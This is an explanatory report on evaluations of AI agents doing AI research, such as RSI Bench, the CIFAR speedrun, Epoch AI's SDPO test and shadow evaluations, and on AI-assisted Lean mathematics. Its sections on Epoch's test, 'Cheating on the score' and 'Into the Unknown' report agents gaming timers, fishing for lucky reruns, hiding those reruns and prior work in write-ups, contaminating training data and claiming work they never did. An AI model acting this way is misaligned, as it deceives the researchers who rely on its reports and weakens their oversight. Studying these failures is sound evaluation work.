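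The official versions are a demanding human baseline because their developers were not limited to ten hours on one processor. But an agent can train a model for one test at a time, while an official model has to perform well on many tasks. Agents had already beaten official models on some narrow targets. The Decoder reported that OpenAI has since let GPT-5.6 Sol post-train a smaller model, Luna.

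*Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes a newer and broader test that still shows large gaps. It has 45 tasks from about 60 AI researchers, ranging from choosing training data to making a finished model run faster. An agent gets a working baseline and up to 12 hours of processor time. It can check its progress any number of times, but the final score comes from a hidden test. The score is the share of the distance between the baseline and a theoretical best that the agent closes. For example, if the baseline solves 11% of problems and the agent's version solves 74%, the agent has gained 63 of the 89 remaining points and scores 71%.

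On 2 December 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra led with an average of 29.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4%. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9%. The agents made real progress on infrastructure and post-training, but no model averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Yi and Gosai blame both the agents' technical skill and their habits of stopping early, testing the wrong ideas and looking for shortcuts.

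These percentages are easy to misread, partly because the theoretical best is sometimes impossible to reach. For instance, a language model cannot predict text with zero error, because text is not fully predictable, so even an excellent result on a task scored against zero error would look small. The benchmark also has no human scores. A specialist with 12 hours of processor time might close 20% of the gap or 60%, and until someone tries it, the 29.7% is more useful for comparing one model with the next than for judging whether models can replace researchers.

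### Tuning, recombination and invention

Tuning, recombination and invention can all raise a score, so a higher score alone doesn't indicate which one an agent used. Tuning changes the numbers in an existing method, recombination applies a known technique to a problem where nobody was using it, and invention produces a technique that isn't in the literature. The boundaries are blurred because most inventions closely resemble existing techniques, but an agent that can only tune will eventually run out of things to adjust.

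The speedrun on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, shows the difference between tuning and recombination. Competitors race to train a network on one A100 graphics processor until it sorts the images with 94% accuracy. In a 2026 test, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each made five attempts without internet access, starting from the fastest existing program, which takes 1.98 seconds.

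Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve that program. The evaluators then gave them an older one that takes 2.59 seconds. Most of the models' speedup came from shortening training from 10.5 passes through the images to between 9 and 9.75. This speedup overstates their contribution, because the evaluators had lengthened the schedule beforehand to make sure the starting program reached 94%.

Fable 5 introduced progressive resizing. Its program trains first on images shrunk from 32 × 32 pixels to 24 × 24, then on 28 × 28, and finally on full-sized ones. Small images contain less information, so training needs slightly more passes, but the early passes take much less computation. The best version took 1.828 seconds, an improvement of 7.6%, and four of Fable 5's five attempts used some form of the idea. The technique was new to the public CIFAR speedrun, but competitors in speedruns on ImageNet,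 a much larger image collection, had used it for years, so Fable 5 was recombining known ideas. In one attempt, Opus 4.8 listed the same technique but never tried it because it wrongly believed that existing programs already did something similar.

There is much less evidence that AI systems can invent new methods. MLS-Bench sets 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning that require a better method and not just a higher score. AI systems can break some human records by trial and error alone, but their results on these tasks are not encouraging, according to 新智元's *代码榜刷满分，AI科研却撞墙？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports that five models also fell short of the target on FrontierML, a set of 25 research challenges. Agents have 12 hours and must devise their own experiments and measures of success.

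In ResearchGym, agents get the data, scoring code and baselines from published papers, but not the methods that the papers proposed. An agent running GPT-5 improved on the baselines in only one of 15 runs, though in that run it also beat the original paper's method. A success rate of one in 15 can still be useful when a reliable score exists, because a user can run the agent 15 times and keep the best result, at about 15 times the cost of a single run. Without such a score, somebody would have to read all 15 results to find the best one.

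Training a model to raise its score doesn't necessarily give it better ideas. *RSI for ML research itself* describes an attempt to improve a model's research proposals with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for successful outputs. During training, the number of proposals that were versions of the same two stock solutions rose from 51 to 119 out of 128. In the same project, a system that ran many proposals, kept the best and generated variations on them did better than human experts on two training tasks. Selecting from a varied set of ideas apparently worked better than reinforcement learning, which taught the model to repeat its safest ones.

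### Epoch AI's test of invention

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) is the most direct test of invention. It compared agents with a human invention that the models had never seen, a post-training method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model often learns only whether an attempt succeeded. With SDPO, the model also sees feedback on the attempt, such as an error message, and works out what it would have written if it had had that feedback from the start. It then trains itself to write that without the feedback.

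Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The models had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide when to stop. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. Epoch AI then compared the models' improvement over the baseline with SDPO's.

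On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower, and some of the improvement came from outside the task's scope. When Epoch AI compared methods at similar training times and counted only improvement within the task's scope, Sol's share fell to 15%. Even that seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had access to. Fable 5 achieved 2%, which is effectively nothing (Owen, 2026, the longer report of the same name).

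Both models presented their work as a success. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random differences in the results, which can give even a worthless method an impressive score. If someone runs the same program ten times and reports only the best score, that score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the program's true average. The models' working notes show that they understood this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

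The write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length, though they did little, and barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye say the statements were not directly untrue. A reader would still have believed that each model had invented something useful, and Epoch AI's researchers had to check every result themselves.

GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI had finished its report, and both did better. But their training data probably included the SDPO paper, and they showed signs of having memorised its details. Astra achieved the highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It didn't mention SDPO when it presented the method, though it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 began to implement SDPO, gave up after several bad experiments, and then claimed as its main novelty a change that contributed little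 to its score. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether the newer models can invent things.

They do provide some evidence about execution. Neither newer model matched the original paper's result, and Fable 5 fell short even when Epoch AI gave it the paper. This agrees with Zhou and colleagues' finding that agents have trouble turning a known method into a complete working procedure.

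The study covers only one invention, and SDPO is a hard standard to meet because Epoch AI chose a human project that had already succeeded. Many never produce a publishable method. Nobody gave a team of researchers the same baseline and 3,000 processor-hours to see how often they would come up with something as good. The results show that two leading models of mid-2026 did not match a good published idea, but they do not show that the models are worse than a typical researcher.

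### Cheating on the score

The propose-and-score loop keeps any change that raises the score, including changes that exploit a flaw in the scoring. Exploiting a flaw in the timer may raise the score by 10%, compared with perhaps half a percent for a real improvement to a mature program. The longer an agent searches, the more likely it is to find such a flaw, and choosing the best of many runs will then tend to select one that exploited it.

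This happened in the CIFAR speedrun, where the score that Fable 5 saw during its work indicated an improvement of 22.0%. The improvement fell to 7.6% after the evaluators removed the illegitimate changes and ran the best program 200 times under stricter timing. Fable 5 had moved some of the image preparation to before the timer started. It had also added a 60-second pause outside the timed part to let the processor cool down and run faster. In other attempts, it submitted trivially different copies of the same program, hoping to get a faster machine, and called them "risk-free lottery tickets on node speed".

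Much of this began after Fable 5 had finished what it considered the real work. The scaffold automatically sent a message telling it to keep improving its solution, and Fable 5 then targeted the timer. It called only its other speedups "genuine", so it seems to have distinguished them from the timer tricks, although it did not treat the tricks as cheating.

PostTrainBench has the same problem. Reviewers flagged 12 of the leading agent's 84 runs for contamination, meaning that test material had got into the training data. A model that has practised on the test questions will score well without being better at the skill. The best run that followed all the rules came from Gemini 3.1 Pro. It scored lower than Opus 4.6 and not much higher than good prompting can achieve without training, according to *To Train or To Game*.

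When a model cheats often enough, evaluators can't settle on a score. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, meaning how long humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time. It detected more cheating than in any public model it had evaluated. R&D World reported that Sol's horizon was about 11.3 hours under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure. The figure would be higher if those attempts counted as successes, and METR warned that the measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation for Sol that the model sometimes cheated and fabricated research results.

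Better scoring does much to prevent cheating. In Prime Intellect's earlier experiments, agents exploited the statistical test by choosing how many runs to count. For the optimiser speedrun, it therefore fixed the seeds, the number of runs and the checking program, and had another language model inspect every run each hour. It switched the inspector off after hundreds of reports found no cheating. Yi and Gosai have agents attack each new scoring program and fix any flaws the agents exploit before accepting it into RSI Bench. Fable 5 took part in both speedruns, and the cheating occurred in the one whose timer could be exploited.

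## Open-ended research projects judged by experts

Open-ended questions have no verifier, so people who know the field have to judge the answers. They have to read closely, because a bad paper can have the same neat tables and confident abstract as a good one. Evaluators have used two kinds of reader: conference reviewers who do not know who wrote the paper, and researchers who have spent months on the same question.

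### Blind peer review

The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI, generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. In 2025 its developers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, where reviewers judged them without knowing their authors. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as arranged beforehand. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the withdrawn paper as the first workshop paper written entirely by an AI system to pass peer review.

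The workshop accepted about 70% of its submissions, so it would have accepted about two out of three average papers. One out of three is slightly worse, though three average papers would get at most one acceptance about 22% of the time. The acceptance showed that software could take a project from an idea to a paper that reviewers considered good enough for a workshop. It was weak evidence that the finding was correct, because reviewers have a few hours per paper and rarely check the experiments.

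Intology's system Zochi met a higher standard the same year with a paper in the main proceedings of ACL, a leading conference on language processing. People helped prepare the manuscript, reviewed it internally and helped answer the conference's reviewers.

Acceptance at a top conference is also partly luck. NeurIPS, another top AI conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a rerun would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The paper also points out that AI systems produce papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many and announce only the successes. If each paper has a 20% chance of acceptance, ten submissions have an 89% chance of at least one acceptance. The AI Scientist's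 developers did disclose all three of their submissions.

### What the code and logs reveal

Zhang and colleagues gave reviewers the experimental records as well as the papers. In their scaffold, ResearchArena, an agent receives only the name of a field, such as compiler optimisation or computer vision, and must choose a question, run experiments and write a paper. Three agents each made three attempts per field in 13 fields, producing 117 papers.

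The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool, first scored each paper from 0 to 10 based on the paper alone. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs, and two of the study's authors inspected each one by hand.

| Agent | Score, paper only | Score, with code and logs | Paper contradicts its code or results | Invented or wrong references | Too few experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
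| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

Judged on the papers alone, Claude Code looked as good as human researchers. The same scoring tool gave an average of 5.59 to papers that ICLR had accepted and 5.34 to papers it had rejected. But every agent's score fell once the reviewers could compare the text with the records. Codex's papers were the most honest, partly because it attempted less and often presented its work as a pilot study. The agents wrote nearly all their experiments in Python, even in operating-system design, where a specialist would normally use a language such as C. Giving Codex more powerful processors did not raise its scores.

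Zhang and colleagues conclude that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a top conference. This conclusion is weaker evidence than 117 rejections by human experts, because they checked the papers for integrity themselves but relied on the AI reviewers to judge novelty. The models are also several versions old. Still, conference reviewers who knew about the contradictions would have had good reason to reject many of these papers, whatever they thought of the ideas.

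### Two questions from unpublished papers

Shadow evaluations use better-informed graders. The agent works on the question of an unpublished paper, and the researchers who wrote it grade the result. The agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training. The graders know which approaches fail, because they have usually tried some of them.

Kirgis and colleagues ran two of these evaluations, using papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. The Personas paper is about stable traits in a language model's behaviour, such as formality or caution. It examines whether researchers can treat a persona as a point in a space of traits and control it by changing the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The agent had to produce a method, evidence on whether the traits can be combined independently, and a test on a behaviour it had not trained for.

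The TabPFN paper is about models that make predictions from tables, such as medical records. These models become less accurate without warning when new data differ from the examples they were given. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy falls, even before anyone knows the right answers for the new data. The alarm also had to stay silent when the data changed without reducing accuracy, and it should use a property specific to this kind of model.

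Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold, with a $3,000 model budget, separate credit for graphics processors and full web access. It could use three outside AI reviewing tools and start helper agents, including one that was given only the finished paper and reviewed it by NeurIPS's criteria. The papers' authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets.

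People intervened three times. They repaired a fault in the scaffold that kept crashing the sessions. When the agents handed in drafts that they themselves rated below the standard for acceptance, the organisers extended the five-day deadline by 24 hours. They also asked for a rewrite because the papers were nearly unreadable.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
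| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| **Overall** | **2 out of 6 (reject)** | **1 out of 6 (strong reject)** |
| Reviewer's confidence | 4 out of 5 | 5 out of 5 |

David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, called the experimental choices "bizarre, and hard to understand". The agent had picked five traits by hand, trained models on text typical of each trait, and then measured success mainly by counting words typical of the trait. A model could do well on that measure by copying vocabulary. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the TabPFN paper, objected that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that they didn't work, and concluded that no such signal could. In Nguyen's experience, these signals don't work, so the agent's observations were probably right, but they did not support its general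 claim. The one method the agent recommended closely resembled existing ones and did much worse on real changes in data than on artificial ones.

### How the projects went wrong

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports five recurring problems that the team found after spending more than a hundred hours on the agents' logs. The most basic was poor judgement about how much evidence a publishable claim needs. The Personas agent had planned to explore three methods over about 42 hours, but it stopped exploring at the five-hour mark, after a quick test of one method gave some positive results, and ignored the other two.

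Criticism made the agents more cautious but not more inventive. The TabPFN agent received a "Weak Reject" in all ten rounds of AI review. It responded by narrowing its claims and adding caveats, which made the paper more honest but did not address the main objections. Kirgis and colleagues call this a lack of creative problem-solving, although some of their coauthors think the agents were unable to move away from their early conclusions.

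The agents also failed to start again when an approach was not working. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and dropped them all within fourteen hours. With more than a hundred hours left, it set out to argue that the alarm it had been asked for was impossible. The instructions may have encouraged this, since they required a paper and did not allow the agent to report that it had failed. But a person with that much time left would probably have tried another approach.

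Neither agent managed its resources well, though both could check their remaining time and money at any time. Both left more than half of the model budget unspent. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, just after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again.

Finally, the agents stopped following instructions they had acknowledged at the start. Both papers ran onto a tenth page despite a nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review. One agent never used its paid credit for refine.ink, the strongest of the reviewing tools.

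Kirgis and colleagues had seen similar problems in pilot runs and had asked Claude Fable 5 to improve the scaffold. The model made sweeping changes based on a single example, which is much the same mistake the research agents made.

### What the agents did well

The agents handled the engineering successfully. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled complete papers. When four rented processors kept crashing because of a missing system directory, the TabPFN agent diagnosed the fault and fixed it. Of the 11 study collaborators who answered a question about this beforehand, nine had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve.

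Both graders thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. Africa was also interested in the Personas agent's finding that training a model only on the *style* of harmful answers did not make it behave badly in general. Other researchers had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can have this effect.

The agents also did not cheat in any significant way. They gave up appealing initial claims when the evidence went against them. When a second test seemed to overturn the TabPFN paper's negative conclusion, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Helper agents misreported results five times, and the main agent, which had instructions to check their work, caught all five. In the runs described earlier, where agents exploited a timer or hid repeated attempts, they had a score to maximise. These projects had no such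 score, which may partly explain the difference.

### Producing research and judging it

The agents' own reviewers found many of the faults that the experts later found. The TabPFN agent's reviewer wrote that "a null over six hand-designed statistics does not establish no advantage", which is essentially Nguyen's complaint. The Personas agent's reviewer noticed that the traits were hand-picked. Over fifteen rounds of revision, these reviewers never recommended acceptance. But they listed serious faults alongside trivial ones, and the agents gave both equal weight.

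Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI systems may be better at judging research than at producing it. If so, developers could train agents to satisfy an AI judge, which might lead to rapid progress. However, both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have seemed just as good a judge.

Zhang and colleagues tested the Stanford Agentic Reviewer on 200 human-written papers, some accepted by ICLR and some rejected. On average, human reviewers had scored the accepted papers 1.52 points higher than the rejected ones, while the tool scored them only 0.25 points higher. Zhang and colleagues judged from the tool's reviews that it would have accepted 76% of the papers that ICLR accepted and 52% of those that ICLR rejected. ICLR accepts about 32% of submissions, so a favourable review from the tool raises a paper's chance of acceptance only to about 41%. Both agents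 in the shadow evaluations could use this tool, and both gave too much weight to its favourable reviews of their early drafts.

A researcher also has to judge experiments before running them. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six models seven recent papers on language processing and asked them to propose small follow-up experiments, make a forecast for each and rank them by how worthwhile they were. Separate agents then attempted all 415 experiments, and three models judged the results. The judges rated 194 as sound, valuable and new, but rated only 73 of these as also going beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way.

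The models' first choice was the most valuable of their five experiments in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. Choosing whichever experiment the model had written down first worked about as well. The forecasts were more accurate than assuming the average success rate, but no more accurate than those of a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the proposals. Models produced all of these labels, and nobody asked human researchers to do the same task, so Kanke's results provide little evidence about how people would compare. They do suggest that the agents' extra reading did little to help them judge which experiments were worth trying.

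The kinds of changes an agent accepts from its critic may also matter. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), an AI critic raised 21 to 26 points in each run, and the agent accepted most of them. In every run, the criticism improved the comparisons and measurements, but the agent kept the research question it had already chosen.

### How much two rejections can show

Two failures are weak evidence about a success rate. A system that wrote an acceptable paper 30% of the time would fail twice in a row 49% of the time, and 30% was the median chance of success that twelve collaborators gave the agents beforehand. The logs and low scores are more informative than the count, because neither paper was close to acceptance and both failed in similar ways.

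No specialist was given the same question and six days to work on it, so there is no human baseline. The original researchers took months and used far more computing power. Kirgis and colleagues reply that they gave each agent only one question from the full paper, and that the graders complained about which experiments the agents chose, not how many they ran.

The graders were also coauthors of the study, knew that an AI system had written the papers, and favoured an approach of their own. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. The team published the reviews, recruited collaborators who disagreed with that view, and wants to include opponents of it in future studies. A sympathetic reviewer might have given the Personas paper a 3, but bias alone seems unlikely to explain a strong reject from a reviewer who could name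 the earlier papers that the agent's method resembled.

The scaffold is a more serious worry. One reader of Kapoor and Narayanan's essay argued that budgeting time, calling in critics and deciding when to stop are jobs for the scaffold as much as for the model. Eight of the twelve collaborators thought that a better scaffold might rescue a failed run, and three were sure it would. The repaired fault also wiped part of the agent's memory each time it occurred. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run, but the two papers were about equally poor, so the fault probably didn't decide the outcome.

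To test whether the scaffold affected the results, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Sol found a dataset with a real change in it, whereas the first agent had mostly worked without one. Otherwise it made many of the same mistakes. It ran experiments that were too small, contributed nothing new and reported a negative result. Both agents managed their budgets badly, but in opposite ways. Sol spent all its money in just over two days, leaving almost nothing for large experiments or writing. The repeat makes it less likely that OpenClaw caused the failures, but it is one run on one question, and Kirgis and colleagues put less work into this scaffold than into the first.

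Kirgis and colleagues initially left out Fable 5 because Anthropic limits the model's abilities in frontier AI research, but they planned further runs on more papers with Fable 5, Sol and Claude Opus 5. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model was not close to substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers.

### Newer models on unsolved problems

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a follow-up, though it comes from another group, and it includes newer models. Ten scientists, nearly all with current or past posts at US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to existing papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. None had a known published answer, and all could be done on a computer. Each scientist set conditions that a good follow-up paper would have to meet, and the agents could read these in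 advance. The agents had internet access and no time limit. If an agent stopped early, the scaffold could restart it up to five times.

| Model | Papers passing every integrity check (of 15) | Papers meeting at least 90% of the success conditions (of 15) | Average share of the scientist's requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 4 | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 | 3 | 80.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 3 | 74.9% |
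| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 2 | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0 | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 60.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 0 | 0 | 52.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 0 | 51.8% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 0 | 44.3% |

None of the 135 papers met all the conditions. This was a strict test, because a paper failed if it missed even one. An agent that met each of 20 independent requirements 83.6% of the time would meet all 20 in only about 3% of papers. The judge found missing or inadequate files, such as a dated plan written before the experiments, in 128 papers. It faulted 83 papers for missing the scientific targets, but not the other 52.

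Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs. In 58 the agent checked its own work too leniently, and in 34 it identified a requirement it had missed but carried on. Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments out of its schedule and then built its completeness check from the same schedule, so the check showed 41 of 41 experiments finished. Sol detected that its method had missed the target and did worse than the baseline on new materials, but wrote the paper anyway. Longer runs of the same agent were no better than shorter ones, which supports Kirgis and colleagues' view that more time would not have helped.

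The results on honesty are harder to reconcile. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant deception by Opus 4.8, whereas all 15 of its papers failed Lee and colleagues' integrity check, nine of them for claiming work that it had not done. The check was much stricter, since any mismatch between paper and code counted. The main agent in the shadow evaluations was also told to double-check its helpers. But false claims of finished work are serious, and two well-supervised runs may have made the model look more honest than it is.

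GPT-6 Astra marked the papers, using marking schemes that Claude Opus 5 drafted and the scientists edited. In a shadow evaluation, the graders do the marking themselves. Astra also ranked first, which makes its lead over the other models somewhat suspect. The steady improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5.5 is more convincing, because there is no obvious reason why Astra's marking would favour one Claude model over another. Neither this study nor the shadow evaluations included GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

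### Learning judgement by replicating papers

If agents lack research judgement, developers might be able to train it, but it is hard to find a reward without a verifier. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using questions that other researchers have already answered.

Each of the 310 tasks is to reproduce one hidden results figure from one of 100 well-known papers. The agent reads the rest of the paper and has an hour and a fraction of one graphics processor to produce the figure. Published papers leave out many details, and the original experiment is often too large to run in an hour, so the agent has to decide which parts of the experiment matter and how to shrink it without changing what it tests. The shadow-evaluation agents got similar decisions wrong when they dismissed good hypotheses after tiny tests.

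An AI judge compares each attempt with the hidden figure. It also examines the code and scores whether the experiment tests the paper's claim and whether the agent used its resources well and behaved honestly. These scores are the reward for reinforcement learning.

The result is Faraday, a fairly small model that directs a much larger one, GPT-5.5, which writes the code. On machine-learning tasks like those in its training, Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone 73% of the time. It had not trained on tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences, but it still beat both models on 60% of them, with an average score 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Falck and colleagues report that Faraday was also less likely to hard-code an expected result or take shortcuts that made its work look better than it was.

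This is a modest gain, and the judge that measured it works in the same way as the one that trained Faraday. As a check, experts with research training ranked attempts, and they agreed that Faraday was better in cases where the judge had rated it higher. Their agreement supports the judge's ratings in those cases, but it doesn't rule out others in which Faraday had only learned to produce work that the judge rates highly.

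Replication probably teaches only part of the judgement that agents lack. It can teach an agent to design a fair small experiment, because the original result shows whether the experiment worked. But somebody has already chosen the question, found an approach that works and discarded the ones that didn't. An agent trained on such tasks therefore gets little practice in recognising that its own approach has failed, which is where agents fell short in both shadow evaluations. Unpublished records of abandoned projects might teach this better. Putting Faraday through a shadow evaluation would be a direct test.

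## Mathematical proofs found by AI and the human part in them

The agents in the shadow evaluations had no reliable way to check their claims, but AI systems working in mathematics do. During 2026 they settled a series of conjectures that specialists had worked on for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis in November, and computers checked most of the proofs step by step.

The results were much smaller a year earlier, in 2025, when Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. This Google DeepMind system rewrites programs and keeps the versions that score best. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it slightly improved the best known answer in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. People had chosen the problems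 and the scoring, so this was assisted computation on a large scale.

### What a proof checker certifies

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Computers do the checking because there are too many steps for a person. The most popular system among mathematicians is Lean, a programming language whose small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects each proof. Its users build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

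Lean certifies that a proof establishes the statement in the code, but a person still has to check that this is the statement the mathematician had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. A Lean user could easily write this for all "natural numbers" and forget that in Lean these include zero. The statement is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, and no proof of it will ever compile. An accidental contradiction in a theorem's assumptions is more dangerous, because Lean will then accept a short proof even though the theorem applies to nothing.

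In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of these, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem in its Lean file is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who sees Lean code next to a paper may well assume that it does.

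*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis went through the four checks that Xena recommends. The statement was already in Mathlib, where experts in number theory had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Several proof checkers, written by different programmers in different languages, then accepted the proof. All this took about a day. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also reports that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which matters because anyone can "prove" a theorem in Lean by adding it as an axiom.

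The checkers can have bugs too. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in these bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding software bugs. Some Lean users worried that an agent might exploit one instead of writing a real proof, much as Fable 5 exploited the timer in the CIFAR speedrun. Breitner has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. As a precaution, Breitner wrote a checker with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, and the Riemann proof passed that check too.

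A Lean proof is about the best evidence any field has that a claim is true. It does not show that the theorem is important or new. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced solutions to Erdős problems, but those solutions were already in the literature.

### Formalising proofs that people already had

In 2026, AI systems translated long, known proofs into Lean. People used to formalise such proofs by hand. Hales led the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, which took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic's agents formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days and 13.4 million lines. Line counts are not a fair measure of work, because AI systems write long-winded proofs. One company's agents formalised a theorem on sphere packing in 24 dimensions in 500,000 lines, which pruning reduced to about 200,000.

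Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist with a £1 million grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem over five years, compiled and checked Anthropic's code. He concludes in Xena's *FLT* (2026) that mathematicians learn "essentially nothing" about the theorem from it. The code follows a 1995 account of the proof by Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor, which number theorists already believed. It covers only prime exponents from 17 upwards, and an earlier formalisation by four people covers the smaller ones. Buzzard also promised his funders new material for Mathlib and a document that lets people explore the modern proof, and he doubts that Anthropic will produce such a document. But he was excited about the method, because agents that can formalise thousands of pages in 11 days could check new research as it appears and expose arguments that rest on results "known to the experts" but never written down.

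The classification of finite simple groups is an even larger case. It lists all the building blocks of finite symmetry, and the human proof takes up about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math reports in *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) that dozens of agents directed by its staff formalised the classification in 24 days and found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor. Even the statement is hard to check, because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that fit no general pattern. Most of these are not yet in Mathlib, and Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked them. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since leaving out one of the groups would have made the list incomplete and the theorem false.

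Definitions like these make some of the people who know Lean best nervous about formalizing mathematics quickly. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large, coordinated effort but think a careless one would probably do lasting damage.

Formalisation on this scale is assisted computation by the definition used here, since people had supplied both the theorem and the proof. The work would have taken specialists decades, and the agents had to fill in thousands of steps that the authors had considered too obvious to write down. But they did not have to find out whether the theorem was true or how to prove it.

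### New results by summer 2026

In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, the model used known tools in an area where nobody seems to have applied them before. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematical work, said it had invented nothing fundamentally new but had "executed like an amazing mathematician". Human experts cleaned up the argument and worked out its consequences. Melanie Matchett Wood, a mathematician at Harvard, thought people had made little progress because they believed the conjecture was true. If she is right, the model succeeded partly because it spent time on the possibility that the conjecture was false.

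An August result at Anthropic began with unusually little human expertise. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis and left the mathematical choices to the model. Claude tried 650 ideas, and all of them failed. When Sumner told it to try again, it coordinated about 60 helper agents for a day and a half. Anthropic reports that Claude did not prove the hypothesis but found a new lower bound concerning the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Two of the company's mathematicians then examined the result. Nobody had asked for that bound, so the model had at least some part in deciding what to prove.

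### The Navier–Stokes problem

The most important result of the summer concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move:

∂**u**/∂*t* + (**u**·∇)**u** = −∇*p* + ν∆**u** + **f**, with ∇·**u** = 0

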